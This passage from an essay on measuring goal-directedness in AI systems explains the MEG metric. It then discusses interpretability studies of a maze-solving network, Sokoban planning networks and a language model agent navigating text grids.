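MacDermott and colleagues use a different comparison. They ask how much better a utility function predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. They first construct a family of noisy policies π_β, of the kind used in inverse reinforcement learning, in which actions that are better for that utility function are more likely. The number β says how strongly, and when it is negative, worse actions are more likely. For a system with n possible actions at each step, the maximum entropy goal-directedness is

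MEG = max_β E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n))],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions and the average E is over its actual behaviour.

Take the mouse that can tell where the cheese is, but suppose now that it goes to the right side only 80 per cent of the time. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives the mouse an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese. Then

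MEG = 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 + log 2 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores zero.

By this measure, the ball in the bowl does as well as the best mouse. Suppose we release it at rest on the left and right equally often, and treat the direction in which it starts to roll as its choice. It always rolls towards the bottom, so with a utility of 1 for doing so and −1 otherwise, it scores 0.69. A thermostat that always turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm gets the same score. Both systems easily beat random guessing because they behave regularly, and the score is the same whether that regularity comes from gravity, wiring or a goal.

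A miswired thermostat that heats the room only when the room is already too warm also scores 0.69 for keeping it at the right temperature. MacDermott and colleagues deliberately allow this, because consistently doing the worst possible thing is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently doing the best. They mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

They also searched for the utility function with the highest score. In their test, an agent crosses a windy grid to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When the region was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 for the reward it was designed to maximize. When the region was four squares long, the score was only 18.9, because many other policies would also have done well. But the best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares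 predicted it better. Using a neural network to represent possible utility functions, they found one that scored about 35. The utility function that best predicts a policy can therefore be narrower than the one the policy is optimal for.

The score also depends on what one measures. Every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for a utility function that rewards exactly its own actions, as the brick did. We would therefore learn little from scoring a language model by the text it outputs. But the score may be misleadingly low if a system is strongly directed at something nobody measured. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we might separate true goals from spurious ones by changing the environment or finding out how the network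 works inside.

### A part that represents the target

A thermostat's dial represents its target. Each position corresponds to a temperature, and turning the dial changes the temperature at which the room settles. If a goal is a target that the system's own workings use to select its behaviour, the thermostat has a very simple one. A ball in a bowl has no part that represents where it will stop. Reshaping the bowl changes where the ball stops, but the bowl's lowest point is the stopping place itself, not a representation of it.

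This suggests looking inside a network for a component that encodes the target, and altering it to see whether the behaviour changes. But an alteration can redirect a system without changing its goal. If someone turns a signpost round, a walker heading for the village may end up at the quarry, even though she was still trying to reach the village.

The vehicle shows how to tell the two kinds of alteration apart. Its velocity is w₁(D − s) + w₂(R − s), where D is the position of the door, R that of the red object and s the vehicle's own position. With weights (1, 0), it drives to the door. If the red object is at 7, we can make the vehicle drive there either by fixing the network's door signal at 7, wherever the door really is, or by changing the weights to (0, 1). But when we move the red object to 9, only the vehicle with the new weights follows it, because the new weights gave it a different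 target and the fixed signal only gave it false information about the door.

### A maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind. The network had 3.5 million parameters, and other researchers had trained it to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and headed for the top-right corner in others.

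Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged at some square. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from that square, they could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. They conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. Two attractors would explain these results equally well. A ball released between two hollows also ends up in one or the other depending on where it starts, and someone who measured the distances could predict which.

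About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Researchers inspected these channels and found eleven that were active at the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those eleven with ones recorded in other mazes. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's most likely move where the routes part in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese had been somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent if it had been in the same place. So the channels affect the route mainly, though not only, through the location of the cheese.

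They could also steer the network by setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, chose each square in turn as the target, and averaged the probability of each correct step along the direct route. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting the cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. By Flint's test, the network is partly retargetable, and it is easier to steer to some squares than to others.

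Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but the edits could equally have given the network false information about where the cheese was. In another experiment, they recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted this change while the network was running. The network became much less likely to go to the cheese, but they report that the effect was often the same as keeping it from perceiving the cheese. The channels seem more like the vehicle's door signal than its weights. They help the network find its way to the cheese, but they don't explain why it goes to cheese rather than something else.

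### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that plays Sokoban well, with no built-in planner or explicit model of the game, is planning. They required evidence that the network forms plans and evaluates them, and that the plans affect what it does.

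To look for plans, the experimenters trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction, and another predicted the player's movements. Both did far better than probes given only the board. The decoded routes usually linked boxes to targets. They seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the experimenters made the player wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate.

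To test whether the plans affect the network's behaviour, they built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along either. The network normally chose the short route. They altered its activations to encode "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The player then solved the level by its long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, and pushed the box along its long route in 56 to 81 per cent, depending on the layer edited. Similar edits with random probes succeeded at most 34 per cent of the time.

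If we know only that a network usually gets the boxes onto the targets, we can describe the solved positions as an attractor. That description doesn't cover the routes that the network encodes many moves in advance, or what happens when someone edits them. The experiment is therefore good evidence of the kind of search that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. It is weaker evidence about the goal, because the edits changed the route but not the destination.

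Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning mechanism in a network with the same design. They found that 59 of the 96 channels in its three layers hold the plan. High activity at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. When they stopped these 59 channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37.

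The network's weights show how it builds a plan. Some detect boxes, targets and the player, and start short pieces of route next to them. Others extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. When a piece runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the piece and erases the last few steps. When pieces conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues made the extending weights 1.4 times as strong, which let the network solve a 40 by 40 puzzle although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

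This comes closer to identifying a goal. Eight channels mainly mark the targets, though some also mark boxes or the player, and the network uses the targets' positions to build its routes. If someone moved that marking to an empty square and the boxes followed, the network might only have misread the board, like the vehicle with the false door signal. The weights that start and extend the routes make the network connect boxes to targets rather than to some other feature of the board. To change the goal, someone would have to alter those weights so that routes grew backwards from something else, and then check that boxes went to it wherever it was.

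### A language model in a grid world

For a language model, the goal often comes from the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time to a marked square in grids written as text, with the whole grid visible. Moving the symbol that marks the square gives the model a new target. Whether this counts as retargeting the system depends on whether the prompt is part of the system or its surroundings.

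They compared the model's moves with the shortest routes on 300 grids that varied in size and number of walls. The model made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or exchanging the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect these results if the model is trying to reach the goal but some grids are difficult for it. A system that converges from most starting points, with a smaller basin of attraction on harder grids, would produce a similar pattern.

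Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the model needed it to open a door on the way to the goal, it reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs in these grids, slightly less often than the 75.5 per cent in the same grids without a key.

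The model may value keys a little for their own sake, expect them to be useful, as they are in most games, or just have a habit of moving towards named objects. In each case, a utility function that gave a small bonus for keys might predict its moves better than one without. Counterfactual adaptation could help distinguish these explanations. If the model still went out of its way to pick up the key after being told explicitly that it does nothing, a mistaken belief would be a less likely explanation.

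Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model, because behaviour alone can mislead. A model that fails to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability, and a model with a different goal may behave well when that serves its goal. Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. They also recovered several of the moves the model was planning. The activations held more of the map and the longer plan before the model reasoned in writing about its next move, and more about that move afterwards. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded map, even where the map was inaccurate.

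That consistency helps to separate mistakes about the grid from behavior that isn't directed at the goal. If the model misplaces the goal on its map and moves towards the wrong square, its moves may still be directed at the goal. But reading the goal's position from the activations doesn't show that the model uses it to choose its moves. Testing that would require changing the encoded position and seeing whether the path changes. One would then have to move the goal and the key separately, as with the door and the red object, to see which the model follows.
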